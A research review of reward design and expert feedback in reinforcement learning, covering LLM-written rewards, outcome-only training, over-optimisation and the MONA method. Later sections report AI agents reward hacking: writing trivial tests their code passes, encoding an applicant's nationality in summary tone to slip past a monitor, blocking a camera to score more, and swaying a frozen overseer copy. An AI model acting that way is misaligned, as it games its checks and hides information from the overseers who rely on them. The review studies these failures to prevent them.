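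The paper's own method, RDA, adds a vision-language model that watches videos of each trained policy, scores every part of the task and describes what went wrong. These comments guide the next version of the reward code, while the learner receives only the finished formula. With RDA's reward, the robot pushed the package as instructed. On four humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions more closely, while the human-written rewards largely failed. However, GPT-4.1 rated how closely the robots followed instructions, and it has blind spots similar to those of RDA's own judge.

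Feedback can also help people who write rewards by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in LunarLander's reward. All 11 saw pairs of clips, a person's choice in each pair and the total reward their own weights gave each clip. Six also received a score for how well their weights agreed with the person's choices overall. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so 12 agreements out of 15 give (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

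Agents trained on rewards written with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for rewards written without it (p = 0.042). The spread of the results implies that one of the five unaided practitioners wrote a reward that nearly always worked, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was also slow, with practitioners changing their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, cautions that it can mislead a designer if the person's stated choices don't reflect what they want.

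Later methods search for reward code in more elaborate ways. *RF-Agent* (2026), for example, stores its attempts in a tree so that the language model can draw on earlier ones, and reports better results than previous methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods, including RF-Agent, Eureka and RDA, on up to 21 tasks, with nearly the same amount of training for all but one method. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards, did best overall, and none of the others was consistently ahead of the rest. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped.

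The human-written rewards that came with the benchmarks also had flaws. On a humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. A search that uses such human-written rewards to select new ones can reproduce these flaws, however well the language model writes code.

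### When to write the reward by hand

If the learner can already learn from the outcome alone, a designer may not need to add anything. Every algorithm available in Booth and colleagues' study could learn from the score alone, yet 97% of the participants added their own hints to the reward. In a separate comparison of 107 rewards, the score alone was the best for two of the three deep-learning algorithms.

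A formula is also the better choice when the simulator measures exactly what matters, as with the force on the patient's arm, or when training takes very many steps. Lee and colleagues trained each policy for 50 million steps on their robot-arm tasks. Fan and colleagues paid roughly $0.04 per thousand steps for their decision model. At that price, judging every step would cost about $2,000 per policy, and RDA trains 20 policies in one search. Running reward code on every step costs almost nothing.

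Hand-written terms have one theoretical advantage, because a distance formula automatically provides the fixed potential that the shaping theorem assumes. Designers can also check a formula before training starts. Comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car takes two short calculations, and would have exposed flaws in seven of the nine driving rewards.

Knox and colleagues recommend that a reward measure only outcomes, and that designers keep any advice on how to achieve them separate so that they can still measure performance on the real task. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes one way to write such a reward. The designer works out the basic objectives from a description of the task and finds something measurable for each. A procedure then selects reward terms that don't duplicate each other and fits their weights.

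For a delivery robot, the outcomes might be whether the package arrives, how long the delivery takes and how much force is applied to the package. An expert could judge whether opening a particular door was a sensible next step, which would be much harder to put into a formula than those outcomes.

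## How much experience the feedback saves

A judge that evaluates the delivery robot's choice of doors is worth using if it takes fewer resources than the practice it replaces. Whether it does depends on which resources researchers count, because feedback usually saves one resource but uses more of another.

### What to count

An environment step is one action and its result. One episode may take five steps or five hundred. An expert label is one judgement. A model call is one request to a language or vision model, and it may return one or more labels. The total money and time spent include all of these, plus the computing needed to update the policy.

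Suppose a learner needs a million steps to learn a task from its outcome reward, but only 200,000 with a judge that scores every step. The simulator costs 1 cent per thousand steps and the judge costs 4 cents, about what Fan and colleagues paid for theirs. Leaving out the cost of updating the policy, training without the judge costs $10. Training with it also costs $10, $2 for the simulator and $8 for the judge, even though the learner takes a fifth of the steps. On a real robot that takes one step per second, the judge cuts training from 278 hours to 56, which is well worth $8.

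Some experience is used before the count begins. Xu's trained player, for example, had used more steps than the learner it scored. This makes sense if the player goes on to teach many learners. Muslimani and Taylor's SDP instead uses extra random steps to reduce the number of expert labels needed.

A method can also save updates rather than experience, even though updates were never scarce. Zhang describes CARL, which updates a language model only at the decisions where the model is least certain. CARL matched full training with 72% fewer updates, but this doesn't mean that it needed 72% fewer attempts.

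### More attempts or more feedback

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

| Success rate p | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | over 99% |
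| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 28% | 47% |

The formula roughly fits Fan and colleagues' results on ALFWorld. Their untrained agent had a success rate of 7.6%, so if every task were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail on 53% of tasks. In the first round of training, all eight failed on 56%.

When each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of success, going from 8 attempts to 64 raises the chance of a signal from 8% to 47%. The alternative is to ask an expert which of the eight failures came closest. As p falls, running more attempts soon becomes the less efficient option. An 80% chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, takes about 32 attempts at p = 0.05, 160 at 0.01 and 1,600 at 0.001. A random learner on the ten-press lock needs about 1.7 million attempts for the same chance, whereas an expert has to say "wrong" only 15 times on average.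 If p is 0, no number of attempts will produce a mixed group.

The expert becomes less valuable as the learner improves. When the learner's success rate p is 0.5, nearly every group of eight attempts produces a signal without the expert, who then helps only by identifying which steps led to success. When p is close to 1, most groups contain only successes and the signal disappears again, but by then the learner has little left to learn.

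The chance of finding a success depends on the total number of attempts, not on how they are grouped. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 64 attempts at a task have a 47% chance of including at least one success, whether they form one group or eight groups of eight.

### What the expert can rule out

Good feedback can also save attempts by steering the learner away from places it doesn't need to explore. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove how much this saves for a learner that explores systematically. The learner keeps an optimistic estimate of every action's value, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and always takes the action with the highest estimate.

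The expert gives each state a rough value Ṽ(s). The true value under the best policy, V\*(s), may be higher, but only up to a factor β:

V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the state's value. The learner reduces any estimate that exceeds this bound, and scales its exploration bonuses to the expert's values instead of the length of the episode.

Suppose the learner starts in the middle of a maze, and the best route leads right and is worth 0.9. The expert values the left half at 0.4. If β is 1.5, the left half can be worth at most 0.6, so the learner gives up on it after a few visits and never explores the passages beyond. If β is 3, the limit rises to 1.2, so the left half might be better than the right and the learner has to search it.

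Gupta and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total reward the learner loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. For episodes of H steps with A actions per state, the main term is proportional to

H · βṼ_max · √(S′AT)

Here S′ is the number of states the expert's values cannot rule out, and Ṽ_max is the highest of those values. Without the expert, the comparable term is H²√(SAT), where S is the total number of states. Ruling states out adds a second term that grows only with the logarithm of T.

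Dividing the main term by T gives the average loss per episode. To bring that below a fixed level, the learner needs a number of episodes proportional to S′ and to the square of βṼ_max. By this bound, ruling out half the states halves the number of episodes. Halving the ceiling βṼ_max cuts the number to a quarter, but part of that gain may not need an expert. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its designer already knows that no state has a value above 1.

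The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the learner knows the reward function, and that each state can occur at only one step of the episode. Few robots or language-model agents meet these conditions. The proof also concerns upper bounds, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three small mazes with a reward only at the goal. It helped most in a double corridor, where the learner starts in the middle and one side is useless, and much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. The ceilings contributed more than the scaled bonuses. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but a very large β slowed learning, especially in the corridors, which have few routes to the goal.

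The expert in these tests was simulated by multiplying the true value of each state by a random factor, which required solving the maze first. Even feedback this well informed saves little experience when the task has no large areas to rule out.

### How much outcomes alone can tell

Theory also supports the opposing view, that outcome rewards contain nearly all the information a learner needs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a set of recorded attempts with only a total reward for each. A program looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then trains a policy on those step rewards. With N recorded attempts, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most proportional to

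H^(3/2) · √(C log(M/δ) / N)

M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy produces a pair to how often the recordings contain it.

The bound depends on coverage of individual actions in each state. Researchers had expected to need coverage of whole attempts, which is much harder to get. Suppose only three presses matter on the fifty-press lock, and the state records only the step number and whether the presses that matter have been right so far. A policy that always enters the same correct sequence produces it 4⁵⁰ times as often as random pressing does. But it reaches any given state and takes a given action there at most 256 times as often, so the bound uses 256.

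The result is about credit assignment, not exploration, because the recordings must already cover what a good policy does. On the ten-press lock, where the state includes every press so far, C for random recordings is 1,048,576, so the bound guarantees very little.

Learning from one label per attempt can still require much more experience. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) puts the increase at a factor of H, the number of steps in an attempt, because each attempt yields one label instead of H. For fifty-step attempts, that is a factor of 50. The increase can be larger for a learner that has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that are easy to learn with a reward at every step but not with outcomes alone.

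### Training an agent on outcomes alone

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome-only training has stalled on long tasks because researchers allowed too few attempts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs code to operate nine simulated everyday apps. Each attempt takes dozens of turns and earns a reward of 1 if the result passes every automatic test and 0 otherwise.

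The agent tried each of 90 training tasks 32 times per round. Repeated training on so few tasks can narrow an agent's behaviour until it stops exploring, which the researchers call drift. To prevent this, they used each batch of attempts for a single update and penalised the agent for moving too far from the original model. They also gave every token equal weight, so that long attempts counted in full.

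After 90 rounds, average success had risen from 32.4% to 83.2% on the standard test and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder test that included unfamiliar apps. The agent's official entry scored 86.9% on the standard test and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. The original model solved only 58.9% of the standard tasks even with four tries at each, so the training did more than make it reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve. A similar method improved a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 47.9% on a set of software repairs.

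Pu and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time. The full version scored 79.5% in these tests, which used a lower limit on turns:

| Change | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Partial credit for passing some of the tests | 77.7 |
| Hardest training tasks left out | 73.5 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 |
| Two updates per batch, each on half of it | 62.1 |

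Partial credit did not help, and the small drop may be due to chance. Including the hardest tasks helped, although earlier researchers had found them harmful and left them out. Pu and colleagues attribute the earlier harm to small groups of attempts. When one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.6 and each failure only −0.38, so one lucky attempt dominates the update. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 83% of the groups of eight that contain both successes and failures have a single success, compared with 40% of such groups of 32.

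This is good evidence that outcome rewards can be enough, but weaker evidence that large groups are the reason. The run with eight attempts per task had a quarter as much experience as the large-group run, and the extra attempts might have helped just as much in smaller groups. Pu and colleagues say they did not test this, for example by running groups of eight for four times as many rounds. Each version was also trained only once.

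The results don't rule out that an expert would have helped. The partial credit came from automatic tests on the finished work, not from a judge of individual steps. The researchers tried partial credit only with groups of 32 attempts, where outcomes already supplied plenty of signal. The original model also solved about a third of the standard tasks, and groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten rounds. Prakash and Buvanesh's model, by contrast, never solved the hard graphs.

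The method also depends on a reliable outcome reward. Similar runs stalled near 47% before the researchers fixed faults in the simulated apps, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterward. That difference is larger than any in the table.

All this took 259,200 attempts, about 11 million turns and 2,690 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. At Fan and colleagues' price, judging every turn would add about $440, though AppWorld's longer logs would raise that. A judge that made groups of eight sufficient could therefore save several times what it cost, but nobody has shown that one would.

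### Step credit without an expert

A learner can also get more out of the successes it already has. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to tell steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. If f(s, a) is its estimate that a step came from a success, the new reward is

r(s, a) = outcome reward + λ log [f(s, a) / (1 − f(s, a))]

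The number λ sets the weight of the extra term, and a limit caps the term's size. Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate. If reaching for the bowl gets f = 0.75, the logarithm is 1.10. If reaching for a nearby drawer gets f = 0.2, it is −1.39. The program retrains the classifier as new attempts come in.

Tsao and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward is also best under the outcome reward, provided that actions have no random effects and the program counts visits exactly. If actions had random effects, a step that led to success once might have done so by luck and might not do so again.

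With this method, a large pre-trained robot model reached 90% success on four simulated tasks in about half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, success passed 80% in all three tasks, including two where training on outcomes alone made no progress.

On one set of simulated kitchen tasks, Tsao and colleagues also compared their classifier with a simulated expert, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which estimated the robot's progress from shuffled video frames to provide the reward. The robot learned faster and ended with a higher success rate with the classifier. The researchers could not afford to run Gemini in their other experiments, which also favours the classifier. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap, since Liuchen and colleagues got better results by asking for the furthest phase reached than by asking for a score.

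The classifier can't be trained without examples of success. The large robot model already succeeded 10% to 30% of the time on its four tasks. When the learner started from scratch, the researchers supplied 200 successful demonstrations. In that setting, the method did no better than GAIL, an older technique that imitates demonstrations and ignores the outcome reward.

Language-model agents can use hindsight instead. In HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduced, the learner reviews its own attempt:

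1. The program adds the successful outcome to the learner's prompt and measures how likely the learner now finds each action it took.
2. It divides each probability by the average over the attempt.
3. It multiplies the attempt's return by this ratio to get the step's credit.
4. It standardises the credit and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

If three actions get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, and their ratios to that average are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The first action therefore gets three times the credit of the last. A failed attempt has a return of 0, so all its steps get 0 credit whatever their ratios. This means HCAPO cannot provide a learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, while a judge such as DM-PRM can.

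With a 7-billion-parameter learner, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. The review took about 8% of the training time. HCAPO also shortened WebShop attempts from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, a saving that would not appear in a count of episodes.

However, GiGPO, which also needs no judge, reached 90.8% and 72.8%, so a paid judge may not add much more. With 1.5-billion-parameter learners, HCAPO reached 87.0% on ALFWorld and 68.5% on WebShop, three to four points below GRPO with DM-PRM in Fan and colleagues' study. The two studies' GiGPO results differ by about a point or less, but their GRPO results on ALFWorld differ by more than six points, so a gap of three or four points is not firm evidence of a real difference.

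Outcomes can also be used to train a judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that reads a solution, writes out its reasoning and predicts whether the solution is correct. Accurate predictions imply that the reasoning contains information about which steps are valid, but only if the model cannot predict the result from superficial features of the solution and the result depends closely on the steps.

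### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Many of these results come from comparisons that are fair in only one respect. Tsao and colleagues gave each method the same starting policy and the same number of robot steps, which suits robots because steps are their scarce resource. Tan and colleagues copied their baseline figures from earlier papers and matched the settings, rather than running the methods side by side.

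*Let's Verify Step by Step* reports a better-controlled experiment, which trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, with up to 200 per problem, and changed only the labels. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every dataset size. Part of the advantage over checking final answers came from solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a final-answer check marks as correct. But step labels also beat outcome labels from a larger reward model that could detect such solutions. That larger model supplied the step labels too, and the comparison leaves out the resources used to train it. The experiment also did not test learners trained with the resulting reward models.

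Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment for language models. Nearly all compared their method with one that gives credit to whole attempts, but only 19 fully matched the two methods on model, data and budget. Only 10 repeated the training, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Zhang found no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computing is better used on more attempts or on finer credit, but expects finer credit to be the better use as attempts get longer.

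A decisive experiment would compare groups of eight attempts with a judge, groups of eight with hindsight credit, and as many plain attempts as the budget allows. Each version would use the same model, tasks, outcome check and training algorithm, and have the same total budget in money or computing time, including any training the judge needed. Each would have several training runs.

A judge that uses little training time needs to help only slightly to pass such a test. Fan and colleagues' judge took so little of the training time on ALFWorld that removing it would not free enough time for even one more attempt per group of eight. At p = 0.01, a ninth attempt raises the chance of a mixed group only from 7.7% to 8.6%. The experiment should also report results separately for tasks the learner never solves at first, rarely solves and solves half the time, because an average over all three could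 hide the cases where the judge is worth using.

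## What the trained policy takes from its expert

Two learners that need the same amount of training and succeed equally often may still behave differently. An expert's feedback may help a learner reach the same best policy sooner, steer it towards one of several equally good policies, or lead it to a worse policy that suits the expert. The result depends on both the quality of the feedback and how the learner uses it.

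### Three routes to the treasure

Suppose a maze has three routes to a treasure worth 10 points. The north and east routes take six steps each, and a hidden passage takes four. With a discount factor of 0.99, each six-step route returns 9.51 points and the passage returns 9.70. The expert knows only the north route and approves of every step along it.

If a program converts this approval into a potential, the shaping theorem ensures that the passage is still the best route. The learner may try the north route first but can find the passage later by exploring. If the program instead adds 0.1 points for each approved step, the north route earns 0.59 points more, or 10.10 in total. The learner now does best by going north, although the passage is better for the task. In a maze without the passage, the bonus would do no harm, because it would only make the learner choose north over east.

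The table assumes that the learner explores and trains for long enough:

| How the learner uses the feedback | Where it can end up |
|---|---|
| As a potential added to the task's reward | A best policy for the task, though the feedback may influence which one |
| As guidance on what to try, which fades (DQN-TAMER) or which experience can outweigh (Advise) | Usually the same, unless the guidance stays too strong |
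| As points added to the task's reward | A worse policy, if the points outweigh what the task loses |
| In place of the task's reward (TAMER, COACH, learned reward models) | Whatever the feedback favours |

Guidance can stay too strong when an expert keeps repeating the same mistake. In Advise, with C = 0.8, each "wrong" label beyond the number of "right" labels divides an action's weight by four. After ten of these, entering the passage has about a millionth of its original weight, so the learner may never try it often enough to learn its value.

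A learner can also end up with a worse policy when the expert's judgements are accurate. The WebShop agent learned to browse instead of buying because its searches really were better than its purchases.

### An oracle that knew one way to win

A scripted teacher built from a single solution treats every other solution as a mistake. That fits Advise's assumption that each state has one right action, but it doesn't fit most games. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, compared such a teacher with people. They trained a policy that always won at Pac-Man and used it as an oracle. The oracle marked an action "good" if the policy would have taken it and "bad" if not. It gave no feedback on actions that had never come up in its own training.

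The human teachers were 26 volunteers. They watched five-minute videos of games the researchers had played, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The oracle judged the same actions. A learner then played 1,000 games with each set of labels, using Advise's formula with C = 0.7. The scoring was the same as in Griffith and colleagues' games, plus 10 points for each pellet.

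The table gives the average score over the 1,000 games on two boards:

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The oracle added 18 points on each board, while people with open instructions added 36 and 59. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to do better. They found that it had marked down moves that belonged to other ways of winning, though it was right in dangerous positions where only one move escaped the ghost. The researchers suggest that people did better because they could approve of several good strategies. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the oracle and the people also stayed silent about different actions.

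These scores measure how quickly the learners improved. Every learner eventually found an optimal policy on both boards, because the labels only influenced which actions it tried, while the game's own rewards determined the value of those actions. The oracle's narrow view therefore slowed learning but didn't make the final policies worse. The averages don't show whether it also steered learners towards its winning route. If the program had also counted the labels as rewards, a learner that won by another route would have kept losing points for it.

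People's advantage over the oracle also depended on their instructions. With open instructions, they gave no feedback on about 30% of actions. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, and the other half that it would treat silence as a sign it could have done better. Both groups judged mirrored versions of the earlier videos so that they would not recognise them. Those told that silence meant approval did no better than the oracle.

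The learner did better when the program counted silence as "good", whatever the volunteers had heard. This may be partly because the videos showed better play than random moves. Even labeling every action "good" worked better than labeling every action "bad".

An oracle that had the value of every action, instead of just one winning route, could approve every optimal move.

### When the learner exploits the judge's errors

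A learner trained on a judge's scores tends to find behaviour that the judge overrates, and searching harder makes this more likely. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher score from the judge than any good answer. A program that picks the highest-scoring of four answers will choose one of these bad answers 0.4% of the time. If it picks from 5,000, it will do so 99% of the time.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. This model's scores counted as the true ones, and it labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained to predict these labels, and a language model was then trained on the scores of one of these smaller models. The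 true score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true score R well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The number α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the imitator's errors reduce that gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to its starting value when d is 7.4.

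Simple random errors would not produce this fall. If the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of any rise in the score is real. True quality would then improve more slowly than the score, but it would not decline. A decline suggests that the learner has reached behaviour where the judge makes a different kind of error.

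Larger imitators and more comparisons led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the imitators were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the imitator more than a smaller one. Penalising the policy for moving away from its original version had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Pu and colleagues' agent did benefit from a similar penalty, but its reward came from automatic tests.

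Gao and colleagues kept each imitator fixed while the policy changed. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, learners also went wrong when all the labels came from the start of training. Fresh labels on the learner's current behaviour can correct a reward model that overrates it, provided the expert can recognise the problem.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging answer quality. The same formula fitted the results. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

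A general model prompted to act as a judge can fail because of what its instructions leave out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming problems. The agent first wrote tests for its own program, and a prompted model scored them for validity and correctness. The agent then wrote the program and earned reward for passing those tests. The judge did not consider whether the tests covered the whole problem.

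With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. It then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. The judge could be right about each test and still miss this plan. The agent's measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

### Approval in place of later outcomes

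Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high reward for a strategy its designers don't want, and the strategy needs at least two steps to work. Their remedy is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the reward for the finished program back to the step that wrote the easy tests, and MONA cuts this link. The learner chooses the action with the highest

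r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, a simulated expert that estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Later rewards are ignored, as in TAMER. The formula resembles Cheng and colleagues' method at λ = 0, but MONA keeps this dependence on the expert throughout training because the dependence limits the learner to plans that make sense to the overseer.

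On the programming problems, both kinds of learner received the same judge's scores. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. It had no reason to learn to write easy tests, because doing so no longer brought it any later reward.

In a second task, the agent decided on loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that decisions based on cash flow were right 70% of the time and decisions based on nationality were always right.

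The ordinary learner passed on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion, then accepted or rejected the loan accordingly. Swapping the nationalities in the applications sharply reduced its accuracy, while the MONA agent's accuracy stayed the same, at about the highest level possible without using nationality. The monitor probably didn't cause the ordinary learner to hide the information, since the agent still hid it in a run that accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

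The third task is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole adds 1 point, and every step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors this trick, since it would return 1.85 if it took 15 steps, while the intended solution would return 0.95 if it took 5. The MONA agent received approval based on the values of a policy that used only one box, so it got none for blocking the camera.

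*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the published runs with a neural network, the ordinary learner used the trick in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, those figures were 0% and 99.9%.

MONA requires that the overseer not base its approval on what actually happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval obtained by having a frozen copy of the loan agent finish the episode. The learner soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. The requirement rules out labels from repeated attempts, such as Math-Shepherd's, and would also rule out a judge like DM-PRM, whose log ends with the outcome. Much of the feedback that helps with credit assignment is therefore unavailable to MONA.

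MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also earn reward by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

The drawback is that the learner cannot benefit from a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. In the maze with three routes, an overseer that approves only of the north route permanently keeps the learner out of the passage. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, and a learner trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to find it. In Go, this restriction would have no benefit to offset the loss, because the reward for winning is exactly right. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for tasks where the measured outcome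 is unreliable and overseers cannot trust themselves to spot every failure, but they did not advise using it on the systems of 2025.

When noise was added to the approval in the grid task to mimic a poor overseer, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, but looking too far ahead brought the camera trick back. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it did the task properly.

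Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned overseer. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to the trick, and the reward was the difference between their outputs. The best version never used the trick, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, so the low figure may be due more to too little training than to a bad overseer. The short training also makes the absence of the trick weak evidence that the overseer prevented it, since an agent that can hardly do the task is unlikely to manage the harder trick.

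### Scripted labels and people's labels

A policy that learns its expert's preferences will behave as people want only if the expert judges as people do. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing their own choices between clips with those of a scripted teacher that added up the true reward. They often disagreed with the teacher in every task. In one pair of clips from the maze, the teacher chose the robot that was closer to the goal, even though that robot had flipped over. In a walking task, the teacher did not take a fall into account.

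The researchers' labelling rules explain part of this. The rules for the maze, for example, ranked a fallen robot below a moving one even if the fallen robot was closer to the goal. A script with the same rule would have agreed with the researchers more often. The upright posture in Christiano and colleagues' Ant task is a similar case.

The choice of labels also affected which method looked best. The table shows average scores on four sets of recordings of hopping and walking robots, where 100 is an expert's level and a learner trained on the true reward scored 84:

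| Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only, equal weights | 80 | 62 |
| Earlier steps too, equal weights | 86 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 80 | 84 |

The Preference Transformer leads by 13 points with human labels but is no better than the simplest model with scripted ones. A researcher who had tested the three models only with scripted labels would have picked a different one. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the hopping results varied widely from run to run.

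The maze scores from the same study need more caution because the benchmark has a bug, which An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. The goal moves from episode to episode in the recordings but stays the same in the test. When they corrected the test, the average score of the learning algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used fell from 61 to 7. The results with both kinds of labels are therefore weak evidence of how well the robot can reach a given goal.

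An and colleagues also trained policies directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. On difficult control tasks, these policies did better than standard methods trained on the true reward. The gain may come from the labels, the training method or both, but it shows that human labels can be at least as good a training signal as the true reward.

Language models also differ from people as judges. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of a customer-service agent in 165 tasks and then rated the agent. Language models gave higher ratings for the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%.

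Generous ratings harm training when a judge inflates the scores of bad work more than those of good work, because improving then earns the learner less extra reward. Uniform generosity can be harmless. In GRPO, for example, adding the same amount to every attempt's score doesn't affect training.

A test of the judge's rankings is therefore more informative. *Interactive Visual Gym*, a 2026 study by Zheng, Ma and colleagues, has two language models judge an assistant that guides someone through tasks such as cooking. The judges can read the simulator's record of what happened. Their scores agreed with people's preferences 78.5% of the time. The remaining 21.5% is about twice the error rate of B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which often hurt learning badly. However, some of the disagreement may come from differences in taste, since people also disagree with each other.

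### When a model plays the user

A judge scores the agent's work, while a simulated user determines which situations the agent faces. An easy-going user never gives the agent a difficult conversation to learn from, which is a different problem from a lenient judge rewarding bad work. Evidence about simulated users shows how much a model's imitation of a person can change an agent's results, but it therefore can't show whether a judge's step scores are right.

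*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) kept the same customer-service agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, but on only 18 of the tasks, chosen so that success with a simulated customer averaged 50%. The overall gap between simulated customers and these people is therefore about five points.

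The gaps on particular tasks were larger. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Part of the first gap is probably chance, because the agent had attempted each task only five times. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

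The simulated customer also represented speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

Newer models have not closed the gap between simulated and real users. *MIMESIS* reports that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading models played the user. When the user was played by either of two small models not trained as assistants, success was about 15 points lower than with real users. Simulators trained for the role came within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

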